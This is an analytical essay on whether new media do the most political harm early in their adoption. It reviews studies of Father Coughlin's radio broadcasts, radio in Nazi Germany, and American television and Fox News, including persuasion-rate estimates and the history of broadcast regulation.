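Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, began broadcasting in 1926. The CBS network began carrying his program nationally in 1930 but dropped him a year later because he would not tone down his attacks on bankers. He then bought time from individual stations, and by the mid-1930s he had about 30 million weekly listeners. He supported President Franklin Roosevelt at first, but by 1936 he was telling listeners that Roosevelt was a liar controlled by bankers and communists, and he had helped found a party to run against Roosevelt.

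Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, measured how Father Coughlin's broadcasts affected Roosevelt's vote in 1936 by comparing places where hills made the radio signal stronger or weaker. Of the 33 stations that carried Coughlin that year, 25 had already carried him in 1933, when he still praised the president, so he is unlikely to have chosen them to hurt Roosevelt. Coughlin had no stations in the South. Elsewhere, a signal one standard deviation stronger cut Roosevelt's share of the vote by 2.4 percentage points, and by about 3.4 points in the most Catholic counties. Signals from network stations that did not carry Coughlin had no clear effect, so radio in general did not cause the loss.

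Wang turned this into a persuasion rate with the help of a Gallup poll. The same increase in signal raised regular listening by 12.1 percentage points, so for every 100 extra listeners Roosevelt lost about 20 votes. Wang estimated that 70.7% of voters would have backed Roosevelt without Coughlin, which means that only about 71 of those 100 listeners had a Roosevelt vote to change:

$$f = \frac{0.024}{0.121 \times 0.707} \approx 0.28$$

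The 70.7% figure looks too high. Roosevelt averaged 58.4% in these counties, and Gallup's figures suggest that 27.5% of Americans had listened regularly. A persuasion rate of 28% would then have lowered his vote by about 5 points, not the 12 that 70.7% implies. Correcting the figure would change the persuasion rate only slightly. The poll is a bigger weakness, because Gallup asked people in 1938 what they had listened to before the 1936 election and recorded only which state they lived in.

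The signal estimates are open to question too. Wang used a model built for frequencies above 20 MHz, but Coughlin's AM stations broadcast at around 1 MHz, where signals bend around hills more easily. The predicted signal matches the poll on where people listened, but hills may explain less of the difference in signal between counties than the method assumes.

Coughlin's 28% rate is more than twice the 11.6% rate for Fox News sixty years later, as the early-window hypothesis would predict, but we can't tell how much of the difference came from the newness of radio. Coughlin was also a priest and a gifted speaker who offered simple answers during the worst depression in American history. Roosevelt still won 46 of the 48 states, so Coughlin did not change the result.

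Coughlin's later broadcasts did more obvious harm. In 1938 he began attacking Jews openly, and his newspaper serialised *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forged account of a Jewish plot to rule the world. Wang used FBI records to find the 54 cities that in 1940 had a branch of the German-American Bund, the country's leading pro-Nazi organisation. Increasing the strength of Coughlin's radio signal by one standard deviation made a city about 9 percentage points more likely to have a branch. That is a very large effect for something so rare, so the exact figure is somewhat doubtful.

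The timing is more convincing evidence. In the American Economic Association interview *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang said that the link with the Bund appears only after Coughlin's antisemitic turn. Listeners had more experience of radio and of Coughlin by then, but this did not protect them when he changed his message. Wang also found that his attacks on Roosevelt had less effect in counties where more people could read, which suggests general education helped more than familiarity with the medium.

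| Case | Age of the medium | Audience | Measured effect | Rules at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Birth of a Nation*, 1915–19 | 10–14 years | About 10 million in two years | More lynchings in the month after arrival; more Klan chapters later | Local and state censorship, seldom effective against this film |
| Coughlin against Roosevelt, 1936 | 16 years | About 30 million a week | Roosevelt's vote down 2.4 points per standard deviation of signal | Licensing; equal opportunities for candidates |
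| Coughlin's antisemitic broadcasts, 1938–40 | 18–20 years | Tens of millions across the 1930s | Pro-Nazi branches up 9 points per standard deviation of signal | The same, plus the broadcasters' code from October 1939 |

Film's age is counted here from the first nickelodeons, and radio's from its first regular broadcasts. All three cases fall in the second half of the adoption window, when the audience was already large. That fits the reach explanation, but neither Ang nor Wang measured the earlier years, so their results can't show whether harm was rising or falling.

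### How the rules formed

Congress regulated radio well before Coughlin became a national figure. Stations had been interfering with each other's signals, and the Radio Act of 1927 required them to apply for licences. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Radio Act of 1927*, regulators were to grant licences in the "public interest, convenience and necessity." A station that gave time to one political candidate had to offer equal opportunities to the others. The Act banned obscenity but had few other rules about content, and it denied regulators the power to censor. EBSCO, a reference publisher, notes that the large broadcasters preferred to regulate themselves and that the government encouraged them to do so.

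The Communications Act of 1934 created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and, as the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Act of 1934* explains, kept the public-interest standard. Meanwhile, the German government was putting its radio stations under direct political control. American law avoided this, but it gave nobody an easy way to deal with Coughlin. Because he was not a candidate, his opponents had no right to equal time.

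The broadcasters dealt with him themselves. In July 1939 their trade body, the National Association of Broadcasters (1939), adopted a code under which "time for the presentation of controversial issues shall not be sold", except in election campaigns. Stations were to give such time away and divide it fairly. The association argued that selling it would let the richest buyers control public debate. Another clause forbade attacks on anyone's race or religion. The code had no legal force, and the likely penalty for breaking it was expulsion from the association.

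When the code took effect that October, forty-odd stations were selling time to Coughlin, according to *Code Committee Considers Coughlin Ban* (1939) in the Heinl Report, a trade newsletter. The association's committee ruled against him. Broadcasting's *First Code Act Brings NAB Discord* (1939) reported that Elliott Roosevelt, a commentator and the president's son, ignored the new rules. Coughlin's home station in Detroit complained that the rules violated free speech. The American Civil Liberties Union defended them, and the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Civil Liberties Union Defends Radio Code* reported that the same station had recently refused airtime to a minister who wanted to answer Coughlin.

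Coughlin's broadcasts ended in the spring of 1940. He tried to return that autumn, but no New York station would carry him, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Air Code Gives Coughlin Difficulty in Finding Outlets for Radio Talks* (1940). Only a small Newark station and a few others like it seemed likely to take the programme. The broadcasters' association later called his exclusion "a real milestone in self regulation", according to the agency's *N.A.B. Hails Barring of Coughlin by Radio Stations*.

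New norms helped to end Coughlin's broadcasts, which probably prevented some further harm, but the effects of what people had already heard continued. A one-standard-deviation stronger signal still lowered Roosevelt's vote share by about 3 percentage points in 1940 and 1944. The effect on the Democratic vote shrank after Roosevelt died in 1945 but did not disappear until 1972. War bond purchases per person in 1944 were also about 17% lower for each standard-deviation increase in signal strength.

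The outbreak of war in Europe a month before the code took effect also helped, because it made a broadcaster with Nazi sympathies harder to defend. Coughlin went on publishing his newspaper until 1942, when the federal government banned it from the post and his church ordered him out of politics. None of this required listeners to become more sceptical, because a few hundred station owners could keep Coughlin off the air even though millions of people still wanted to hear him. That would not have worked if he had been able to broadcast without them.

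The rule against selling time did not last either. It kept trade unions as well as demagogues from buying time, and in 1945, after the United Auto Workers complained about a station in Ohio, the FCC said that such a blanket refusal was against the public interest. By the early 1960s, when radio was about forty years old, three right-wing broadcasters were each on more than a hundred stations, according to the Cato Institute. The Coughlin case shows that an industry can remove a harmful speaker from a medium, but it is poor evidence that a medium becomes safe as it ages.

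### What radio did for its listeners

Radio also brought political benefits in these years. In *Radio's Impact on Public Spending*, Strömberg (2004) studied a large relief programme in the New Deal, Roosevelt's response to the Depression. Counties with more radio listeners received more relief money, even after he adjusted for poverty, unemployment and other differences. He argues that voters with radios knew more about what politicians were doing for them, which gave politicians more reason to look after them.

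This benefited listeners, many of whom lived in remote places that newspapers reached slowly. The country as a whole may not have benefited, because some of the money may have come at the expense of equally poor counties with fewer radios. But it shows that people could use radio to hold politicians to account while it was still spreading, so a full account of radio's early years has to include this as well as Coughlin.

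### Alarm about new media

A more basic objection to the early-window hypothesis is that much of the popular evidence for it shows only that people worried about media when they were new. If worry always peaks early, there will be many alarming stories about young media even when the harm is small or comes later.

The most famous example is Orson Welles's radio play *The War of the Worlds*, which CBS broadcast on 30 October 1938. The play told much of its story through fake news bulletins about a Martian invasion. Newspapers reported the next day that terrified listeners had fled their homes. In *The Invasion from Mars* (1940), the psychologist Hadley Cantril estimated that six million people had heard the play and more than a million of them had been frightened.

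In 2013 the media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argued that newspapers had largely invented the mass panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds*. A ratings company telephoned 5,000 households that night, and only 2% said they were listening to the play. Newspapers had been losing advertising to radio and had good reason to make it look irresponsible. Letters to Welles show that some listeners were frightened, but there is no good evidence of crowds in the streets.

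The psychologist Amy Orben described a recurring pattern in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). People worry about a new technology, often because of its effect on children, and politicians ask scientists for answers. The scientists build little on earlier research into older media. Before they reach firm conclusions, another technology arrives and public concern shifts to it. One of her examples is a 1941 study in which the American paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she examined were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film.

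Orben's cycle undermines a common argument for the hypothesis, which is that people stopped worrying about radio dramas because society adapted to them. If people stopped because they had begun to worry about television instead, the end of their worry is not evidence that radio had become less harmful, or that it had ever been harmful.

Alarm about AI grew quickly in the news after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2025), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, analysed 5,846 news articles from the six months before and after the launch. Coverage of AI rose about tenfold, and journalists linked AI more closely with danger and risk. This looks like the start of Orben's cycle, but justified warnings would produce much the same pattern. The technology had changed as well as the coverage, so counting worried articles can't show whether the worry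 was reasonable.

The objection is strong against arguments that use public alarm as a measure of harm, but much weaker against Ang and Wang, who counted lynchings, votes and branches of extremist organisations. A medium can also do real harm even when fears about it are exaggerated. *Radio Censorship* (Summers 1939), a collection of articles for debaters, listed *The War of the Worlds* and Coughlin together under "Radio programs under fire." Both caused alarm, but lasting harm has been measured only for Coughlin.

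Alarm can also be missing when the harm is serious. In 1915 a reviewer for the trade magazine *Billboard* wrote that no sane person could object to anything in *The Birth of a Nation*. The NAACP warned that race relations were never the same in a place after the film had played there, but officials in most of the country let it run.

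## Radio in Germany, 1923–1945

German radio lets us study what happens when a government takes over a medium, which American radio doesn't because it stayed in private hands. Regular broadcasting began in Berlin in October 1923, under state supervision from the start. The politics of the programmes changed abruptly in 1929 and again in January 1933, when Adolf Hitler became chancellor, but the audience grew fairly steadily throughout.

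In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Adena, Enikolopov and three other economists used those changes to estimate how radio affected support for the Nazi Party. They found that radio reduced the party's vote until Hitler took office and increased it afterwards.

Germany had almost no radio subscribers at the start of 1924 and nearly 5 million by the end of 1933, in a population of 65 million. A third of households owned a set in 1934 and 65% in 1938, so the period of adoption ran from about 1924 to the end of the 1930s. A subscription cost 2 marks a month, about two hours' pay for a skilled worker, and nearly all sets needed mains electricity. Early listeners therefore tended to be townspeople with some money to spare.

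### How the economists measured radio's effect

Adena and colleagues had election results for 958 districts and records of antisemitic acts for 1,391 cities. They predicted the strength of the radio signal in each place from the terrain and the transmitters' position, frequency and power, as Wang later did for Coughlin's broadcasts.

The German data had two advantages over the American data. Broadcasters kept adding transmitters and making them more powerful, so reception in many districts improved between elections. This let the researchers compare the same district across elections, which ruled out the influence of anything that stayed the same there, such as its main religion. They also had the number of radio subscriptions in each district in April 1931, 1932 and 1933, a much more precise guide to the audience than Wang's poll.

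To find out when the content changed, they listed the radio appearances of prominent politicians from January 1923 to the eve of the March 1933 election. There were few before 1929, but the number jumped that year and kept rising.

As a check, the researchers tested whether radio reception affected election results from before stations carried political news, and found no effect. They also got much the same results whether they compared districts with each other or each district with itself over time. Finally, they measured how much their estimates changed when they adjusted for known differences between places, and used this to judge how large unknown differences would have to be to explain the results away. They concluded that differences that large were unlikely.

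The signal model is the weaker part of the design because, as in Wang's study, it is meant for higher frequencies than the stations used. Subscription figures avoid this problem but introduce another, because people chose whether to subscribe. Using both measures gives some protection against the faults of each.

### Radio without politics, 1923–1928

For its first five years, German radio mostly carried concerts, plays, lectures, sport, weather, shop prices and police appeals for witnesses. Before the election of May 1924, when radio had about 16,000 subscribers, five parties got fifteen minutes of airtime each. Before the election that December, no candidate got any, although the audience had grown to more than 460,000. In 1926 the government banned political content, and stations broadcast nothing about the 1928 campaign.

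Nobody has found any political harm from German radio in these years. This is only weak evidence against the early-window hypothesis, because listeners had no propaganda to resist, so their behaviour can't show whether inexperienced listeners were easy to persuade. The government had also made strict rules before most of the population had radio, which is what people worried about new media usually ask for. A defender of the hypothesis could argue that these rules kept radio safe during its most dangerous years. But then the danger should have kept falling as listeners gained experience, and instead it rose.

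### Government radio, 1929 to January 1933

In 1929 the Nazis and other right-wing parties organised a referendum against the Young Plan, a new schedule for the reparations Germany owed after the First World War. The government replied on the radio, where the interior minister, Carl Severing, told listeners in October that the proposal rested on false premises and concealed crucial facts. The referendum failed because too few people voted, and Adena and colleagues found that radio had reduced support for it.

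Ministers continued to use radio and kept the Nazis off it almost completely. In the campaign for the September 1930 election, every major party got airtime except the Nazis and the Communists. In the presidential election of spring 1932, only the incumbent, Paul von Hindenburg, could broadcast, and he warned that electing Hitler would plunge the country into a deep crisis. Before the July 1932 election, when Chancellor Franz von Papen was trying to win the Nazis over, they got three talks and members of the government gave sixteen. Before the November election, Papen and his colleagues spoke seventeen times and the Nazis not at all.

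Until 1932 these broadcasts mostly defended democracy. Papen's did not, because he governed by decree and wanted a weaker parliament, but by that autumn he too was campaigning against Hitler.

Radio reduced the Nazi vote in this period. The party's share rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 18.2% in September 1930, but it rose by less where people could receive the broadcasts. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3%, close behind the Social Democrats, who came first with 24.5%. Radio also raised Hindenburg's vote in 1932.

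The 1930 estimate looks too large. Suppose a third of voters listened, which is generous, since ownership reached a third of households only around 1934. If 22.3% of those listeners would otherwise have voted Nazi, the share of them that radio put off was

$$\frac{0.041}{0.333 \times 0.223} \approx 0.55$$

A smaller audience would make the share higher still. I doubt that ministers' talks changed the minds of more than half the would-be Nazi voters who heard them, when even Coughlin's persuasion rate was only about 28%. The share may be so high partly because Germans often listened in groups and told others what they had heard, so the real audience was larger than the number of sets suggests. I trust the direction of this result more than its size.

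Radio didn't stop the Nazis, who rose mostly without access to it. They won 37.3% of the vote in July 1932, more than any other party, and had made only four radio appearances by the time Hitler became chancellor.

### Five weeks of Nazi radio

Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, before an election on 5 March. He had never been on the radio before, but he spoke on it 16 times during the campaign. Nazi officials made 28 appearances in all, and their coalition partner, the German National People's Party, made 12. The government kept every other party off the air.

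The effect of radio now reversed. The Nazi vote rose more between November 1932 and March 1933 in places where people could receive the broadcasts. The party won 43.9%, and Adena and colleagues estimate that it would have won 41.0% if somebody had switched the radio off in January. The difference of 2.9 points is about a quarter of what the Nazis gained over those four months. If a third of voters listened, the persuasion rate was roughly

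$$\frac{0.029}{0.333 \times (1 - 0.410)} \approx 0.15$$

If only a quarter of voters listened, the rate would be about 20%. Either figure is plausible for a daily campaign with no opposing voice. The researchers add that the Nazis aimed this campaign mainly at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio, which may have made it less effective.

Repression also increased during those five weeks. After a fire at the Reichstag, the parliament building, on 27 February, the government suspended most civil liberties and arrested Communist leaders. Nazis attacked Social Democratic meetings. If this violence was worst in cities, which also had the best reception, some of its effect on votes could be mistaken for an effect of radio. Comparing each place with its own earlier results doesn't fix this, because the terror was as new as the broadcasts.

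Radio probably didn't decide who would rule Germany. In the March 1933 election, the Nazis' coalition partner won 8.0% of the vote, which brought the coalition to 51.9%. Without Nazi radio, the coalition might have won about 49%, but it would still have had a majority in parliament because the government barred all 81 Communist deputies from taking their seats.

### Denunciations and letters

After the March election the Nazis tightened their hold on radio by dismissing staff they considered unreliable. To enlarge the audience, they had manufacturers mass-produce a cheap receiver, excused more people from the subscription fee, and organised group listening through local party branches. The authorities also prosecuted people for listening to foreign stations or passing on what they heard, which suggests the government was not fully confident that its own broadcasts would persuade people.

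Elections no longer measured public opinion, so Adena and colleagues looked at other signs of support for the Nazis. Radio had not affected Nazi Party membership before 1933, but that year more people joined in places where they could receive the broadcasts. Before 1933, attacks on Jews and other open discrimination were somewhat less common in places with radio, though this estimate is imprecise. In 1933 and 1934, they were more common there.

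For later years, the researchers counted the antisemitic letters that readers sent to *Der Stürmer*, a violently antisemitic Nazi newspaper, between 1935 and 1938. They also used the number of Jews the authorities deported to concentration camps before 1942. They treat most of these deportations as the result of denunciations by ordinary Germans, and so as a sign of how people were willing to treat their neighbours. Both numbers were higher, on average, where people were more exposed to Nazi radio.

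The letters are better evidence of public attitudes than the deportations are, because people wrote them voluntarily. The state deported many Jews without waiting for anyone to denounce them. In October 1940, it expelled about 6,500 from Baden and the Palatinate in a single operation. Local differences in deportations therefore reflect officials' decisions as well as public attitudes.

Nazi radio had its largest effect in places with a long history of antisemitism, and a negative effect where antisemitism had historically been low. The researchers judged this history by what happened during the Black Death of 1348–1350, when people in many German towns blamed the plague on Jews and murdered them. In towns that had a sizeable Jewish community and no such history, exposure to the broadcasts reduced both deportations and letters. The average effect was also larger in places that had voted for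 extreme nationalists in 1924, and in places where land ownership had been very unequal in 1895.

Pogroms during the plague of the 1340s are a plausible predictor of behaviour in the 1930s because earlier research by Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth had found that towns with these pogroms were also more antisemitic in the 1920s and 1930s. The 1924 vote, a much more recent measure, gives a similar result.

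The negative effect means that at least part of the broadcasts' influence must have come from listeners changing their minds, some of them against the regime. Nazi radio could have increased denunciations simply by letting people who already hated Jews know that they could act without punishment, but that can't explain why some towns became *less* willing to take part, since nobody there had less permission than before. Adena and colleagues suggest that people who found the message unbelievable concluded that the government sending it was worse than they had thought. Some may then have resisted, for example by hiding Jews.

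### Age, reach and control

| Period | Reach | Control and content | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1923–1928 | From almost nobody to good reception for 31% of the population in 1927 | State supervision; almost no politics | None found |
| 1929–January 1933 | Under a third of households | Elected and then unelected governments; Nazis almost wholly excluded | Nazi vote 4.1 points lower in September 1930 |
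| February–March 1933 | Under a third of households | Hitler's government; opposition excluded | Nazi vote 2.9 points higher in March 1933 |
| 1933–1941 | A third of households in 1934, 65% in 1938 | Nazi monopoly | More antisemitic letters and deportations on average, but fewer where antisemitism had historically been low |

The most useful comparison in this table is between November 1932 and March 1933. Radio's effect on the Nazi vote reversed in those four months while its audience barely changed, so neither its age nor its reach can explain the reversal. Unless the violence before the March election accounts for the whole result, the cause was the change in who controlled the broadcasts.

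The size of radio's audience still affected how much harm it did. The cheap receiver helped the Nazis reach more listeners, but its importance is easy to overstate, since radio spread at least as widely in the United States without a dictator promoting it.

The difference between towns supports the view that harm depends on existing hostility. Towns with opposite histories heard the same programmes on the same day and responded in opposite ways. If radio were dangerous because it was new, it should have made listeners in both kinds of town easier to persuade.

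None of this evidence shows how radio's age affected its power to persuade, because content and control changed as the medium grew older. Nobody broadcast Nazi propaganda to new listeners in 1924, so we don't know whether they would have been easier to persuade than the listeners of 1933. We also don't know how experienced listeners would have responded to competing voices in 1938, because Germany had no open radio system then. Comparing the 15% persuasion rate of 1933 with the effects on letters and deportations would not help, since voting for a party and denouncing a neighbour are very different acts.

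A better test of whether radio was more dangerous when it was new would compare towns that had received it since 1924 with otherwise similar towns that first received it around 1933, when both began to hear Nazi programmes. Adena and colleagues instead designed their study to measure the effects of control over radio.

The timing of the propaganda also fits the hypothesis poorly. German stations called for a boycott of Jewish businesses in April 1933, but they carried fairly little antisemitic material in the rest of that year and the next. They broadcast a burst of it in September 1935, when the government announced new anti-Jewish laws, and then another lull followed. Stations did not constantly repeat the story of a Jewish world conspiracy until the beginning of 1939. By then regular broadcasting was fifteen years old and most households had a set, so the propaganda was most intense near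 the end of the adoption window.

### How much propaganda mattered

Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, said in August 1933 that the party's way of taking and using power "would have been inconceivable without the radio and the airplane." *A Lesson From 1930s Germany*, an essay about regulating social media, argues that the airplane helped the Nazis take power and radio helped them keep it. It says people misunderstand the remark when they quote it, as they often do, as proof that radio brought Hitler to power. The essay's argument fits the record of who was allowed on the air before 1933.

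Goebbels also had reason to exaggerate, since propaganda was his job. The historian Clemens Zimmermann thinks that Goebbels's boasts misled later historians into treating the media mainly as a means of persuasion, and that propaganda added little to the other causes of the Nazis' success. Others, including the American journalist William Shirer, who reported from Nazi Germany, thought propaganda mattered about as much as Goebbels said.

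Hitler's speeches allow a test of how well Nazi persuasion worked without radio. Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, traced his 455 public appearances between March 1927 and March 1933 and estimate total attendance at 4.5 million or more. Hitler also used new technology for these appearances, including loudspeakers and, from April 1932, an aeroplane that could take him to as many as five towns in a day. Several German states had taken his speaking seriously enough to ban it in the mid-1920s.

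Hitler preferred to speak in large towns where the result might be close, so comparing the places he visited with the rest would be misleading. For each election, Selb and Munzert estimated how likely he was to visit each county, given its size, its past votes, its distance from an airfield and whether Goebbels also spoke there. They matched each county he visited with one he had been about as likely to visit but hadn't, and compared how the Nazi vote changed in the two. They left out places within ten kilometres of the visited areas, because people there might have gone to hear him.

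Most of the estimated effects were within one percentage point of zero. Between 1930 and July 1932, when the Nazis made their greatest gains, their vote grew slightly less where Hitler had spoken. In 1930 his visits seem to have lowered turnout by 2.4 points, hurting the Communists without adding Nazi votes. Selb and Munzert think this may reflect violence against opponents around the rallies.

The study found one clear exception, the presidential runoff of April 1932. Hindenburg allowed only six days for campaigning and did almost none himself. Hitler flew to 21 events, and his vote rose more in the counties he visited than elsewhere. The runoff is the best evidence that the aeroplane helped him, but the effect was small and he lost the election.

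The two researchers could not tell who had attended Hitler's speeches. Comparing counties would also miss any effect that newspaper reports of a speech had across the whole country. They think such an effect unlikely, because the Nazis had little access to radio, newspapers were mostly local, and the party's own national paper sold few copies. They measured only what Hitler added to the rest of the Nazi campaign, which included many meetings with local speakers. Two earlier studies found larger Nazi gains in places with more party events. This could be because the events won votes or because the party held them where it was already gaining.

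Five weeks of radio won the Nazis 2.9 points, although Hitler's earlier appearances in person had won few if any votes. One likely reason is that a rally draws many people who already support the speaker, while radio reached people who would never have gone to one. Another is that his opponents could campaign against him in 1930 and 1932, but by March 1933 they had lost their access to radio and much of their freedom to meet and publish. Selb and Munzert conclude that Nazi propaganda took full effect only once the party had begun to control the state and the media. They point to mass unemployment, weak institutions and a public with little attachment to democracy to explain the party's earlier rise.

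### How early rules helped Hitler to take over radio

Germany regulated radio earlier and more strictly than the United States did. According to the editors' introduction to Großmann's magazine piece *The Radio Critic* (1926), the government at first banned private households from receiving broadcasts because it feared that plotters would use radio to spread plans for a coup. The fear had some basis, since Germany had been through a revolution in 1918 and an attempted coup in 1920. The government lifted the ban in 1923.

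Private investors and the state postal company set up nine regional broadcasters. The Post Ministry collected the subscription fees and came to hold a majority of the shares. According to the Frankfurt art museum Schirn, the companies had no formal rules for their programmes in the early years. By the end of 1925 they had more than a million registered listeners, and in 1926 the government introduced guidelines with several layers of control.

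The government supervised news most closely. A single agency, Dradag, produced the political news for all the stations. The state bought a majority stake in Dradag, and its editors had to follow the official position. In the second half of 1932, Papen's government put the regional companies under the Interior Ministry. The interior minister, Wilhelm von Gayl, ordered every station to carry a daily "Government Hour", in which ministers defended their policies in supposedly unpolitical talks.

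Officials could defend most of these steps as protection for a weak republic, but together they let whoever ran the Interior Ministry decide what the whole country heard. On 30 January 1933 the ministry went to Wilhelm Frick, one of only two Nazis besides Hitler in the new cabinet. The party could now get on the air without having to buy a station, seize one or pass a law. Hitler gave his first radio address on 1 February.

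Newspapers were harder to take over than radio. Germany had thousands of them, with many owners, and the Nazis needed months of bans, closures and emergency decrees to silence the hostile ones. The state had already taken control of the broadcasters, and the Nazis inherited that control along with the government. Klaassen's argument that the Nazi innovation in radio was control rather than content is therefore only partly right.

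Some writers see this as a warning about regulating a new medium early. Reviewing a history of German news policy, the British magazine Standpoint (2019) called the republic's approach an "own goal". It argued that laws restricting social media will also pass to later governments, including ones that the lawmakers who wrote them would never trust with such powers.

The German case supports this warning up to a point. Early regulation had put radio under central control, so Hitler could use it at once, in time for the last election in which other parties could still compete. If stations had been private, the Nazis, who controlled the police, would surely have seized them eventually, as they did newspapers, but it would have taken longer.

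The same controls had kept the Nazis off the air for years. If German stations had sold airtime as American ones did, the Nazis could have bought it, and by 1932 their backers included rich industrialists. Stations with many owners would have been harder for Hitler to take over in 1933, but they might have given him a large audience well before then. We can't tell from these two counterfactuals which system would have been safer, because neither describes a Germany where every party could broadcast.

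Britain shows that a national monopoly doesn't have to end in capture. The BBC was the only legal broadcaster and was also funded by licence fees, but it had its own governors under a royal charter, and ministers did not run its programmes day to day. Britain also never elected a government that wanted to abolish its opponents, so the BBC's independence was never tested in the way German radio was.

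German broadcasters could do little to stop Hitler's government from using their stations. Hans Bredow, the official who had done most to build the system, firmly opposed extremist politics. He resigned the day after Hitler became chancellor (Tworek 2015, *The Savior of the Nation*).

After the war the Western Allies set up regional broadcasters in their zones and tried to keep them free of government control. Bredow returned to head the administrative council of the broadcaster in Hesse from 1949 to 1951. In 1961 West Germany's constitutional court blocked Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's attempt to create a television company under federal control.

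## Television, 1950–2020

Researchers have measured television's political effects over roughly its first seventy years, so it is a better test than radio or film of whether a medium loses its power with age. Commercial broadcasting began in the United States in 1941, but the war halted its growth, and most households bought their first set in the 1950s. By 1960, 87% of households had one, so the adoption window ran from about 1946 to 1960. Private companies owned nearly all the stations, a few national networks supplied most of the programmes, and the FCC issued the licences.

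### Arrival

In September 1948 the FCC stopped licensing new television stations because it had put stations in neighbouring markets too close together on the spectrum and their signals interfered. It did not start again until April 1952, so some counties had television years before others. A big-city station could reach places roughly 100 miles away, so a farming county near Chicago got television early while similar counties elsewhere had to wait. *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow 2006) used these differences as a natural experiment to study turnout in about 3,000 counties.

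In midterm elections, turnout fell by about 0.2 percentage points for each year that a county had television. In presidential years the estimated fall was about 0.07 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Gentzkow's preferred model implies that by 1970 television had cut midterm turnout outside the South by 5.6 points, half of the decline since the 1950s. Estimates from other versions of the model range from 4.1 to 9.5 points.

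Television seems to have lowered turnout because people gave up newspapers and radio for a medium that carried much less politics. The evening news on NBC and CBS lasted only fifteen minutes until 1963, and in 1952 people in counties with television were less likely to be able to name the candidates. Turnout also fell more at midterms in television markets that covered many congressional districts, where a station had less time for each race. This may have damaged democracy, but the harm came from what viewers stopped reading and hearing, and nobody on television seems to have persuaded them not to vote.

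Gentzkow also tested whether the effect faded as television aged. He let the fall in turnout after *T* years of television take the form

$$aT - bT^2$$

If *b* is above zero, the fall slows, then reverses, and the effect disappears when *T* reaches *a*/*b*. His estimates of *a* stayed between 0.16 and 0.19, but *b* ranged from 0.002 to 0.0255 depending on what else he adjusted for, so the effect would have disappeared after anywhere from 6 to 93 years. People also bought sets fastest in the counties that got television early, so a fading effect looks much like a weaker effect in the counties that got it later.

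Hennigan, Calder and colleagues (1982), in *Impact of the introduction of television on crime in the United States*, used the licensing pause to compare crime in places where television arrived around 1951 with crime in places where it arrived around 1955, so each group could serve as a check on the other. They found no consistent effect on violent crime, burglary or car theft. Larceny, meaning theft without force or a break-in, rose in both groups when television arrived.

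Larceny rose when television arrived, four years later in the second group than in the first. The early-window hypothesis predicts this pattern if inexperienced viewers are the most vulnerable. But the pattern would be the same if television affected all viewers, however experienced, and we can't tell from the initial rise whether larceny fell again as viewers got used to the medium. Hennigan and her colleagues doubted that viewers were copying what they saw, because crime shows featured far more violence than larceny. They tentatively suggested that programmes and advertisements full of well-off people had left poorer viewers feeling deprived and frustrated.

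### A new channel on an old medium

Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News, a 24-hour cable channel well to the right of its competitors, in October 1996. By then, American viewers had several decades of experience with television. If experience protects an audience, a new channel should have changed few votes.

DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, compared towns whose cable company carried Fox News by November 2000 with towns whose company didn't. Cable systems had room for a limited number of channels, and each company negotiated separately. One large company offered Fox News in 32.5% of the towns it served and another in only 7.5%, so neighbouring towns often differed in access to the channel for reasons unrelated to their politics. Across 9,256 towns, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more between 1996 and 2000 where Fox News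 was available. Those towns had not been moving towards the Republicans before the channel existed.

Only about 35% of households could get Fox on cable, so the national effect was under 0.2 points, or some 200,000 votes. But DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox moved about 10,800 votes in Florida, far more than the 537 by which George W. Bush won the state and with it the presidency.

The estimated persuasion rate of Fox News depends on who counts as a viewer. It is 3% to 8% counting anyone who recalled watching Fox in the past week, and 12% to 28% counting only people who recorded at least half an hour of it in a diary. DellaVigna and Gentzkow list 11.6% for Fox, the lower estimate in the second range. The higher one, 28%, equals the rate for Father Coughlin's broadcasts in 1936, so comparing Fox with Coughlin can't show that audiences became harder to persuade over the sixty years between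 them.

DellaVigna and Kaplan also considered whether the effect would wear off, and found that it did not. Sensible viewers who don't yet know that a channel is slanted will take its praise of a candidate partly as evidence that the candidate is good, but they should discount the praise once the slant is obvious. Towns that had Fox by 2000 nevertheless moved a further 0.2 points towards the Republicans by 2004, although that change is too small to distinguish from zero. Many of the comparison towns had also gained the channel by then, which should have narrowed the gap, but Fox's audience may have kept growing in the towns that had it first.

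These results are less solid than they look. An earlier draft of the study found no effect. DellaVigna and Kaplan attributed the change mainly to giving larger towns more weight and removing towns with unreliable data. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, later found that nearly 40% of the towns in the comparison group had carried Fox in 2000. With corrected data, the original method gives an effect of 0.26 to 0.36 points.

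### Why the effect of Fox News grew

By the mid-2000s nearly every cable system carried Fox News, so researchers could not compare towns with and without it. Martin and Yurukoglu used its channel number instead. Popular channels tend to have low numbers, and people flicking through channels after a programme often stop before they get far, so Fox gets more viewers at number 25 than at number 65. Cable companies often gave new channels the next free number, so Fox's position depended largely on when each company had upgraded its equipment and signed a contract. The position rarely changed afterwards.

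A channel number one standard deviation lower raised Fox News viewing by about 2.5 minutes per household per week and the Republican vote in 2008 by about 0.3 percentage points. Cable companies do not seem to have given Fox News lower numbers where they expected people to like it. Its channel number did not predict how an area had voted in 1996, or how much Fox News was watched by local satellite subscribers, who had the same channel numbers everywhere in the country. This is good evidence that Fox News was still changing votes twelve years after its launch.

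The two researchers estimated the channel's total effect with a model in which people prefer news that matches their views, and their views then shift towards those of the news they watch. They used it to simulate each election with Fox removed from cable.

| Election | Republican vote lost without Fox on cable | Share of Fox's Democratic viewers who switched | Effect of three more minutes a week on a centrist |
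|---|---|---|---|
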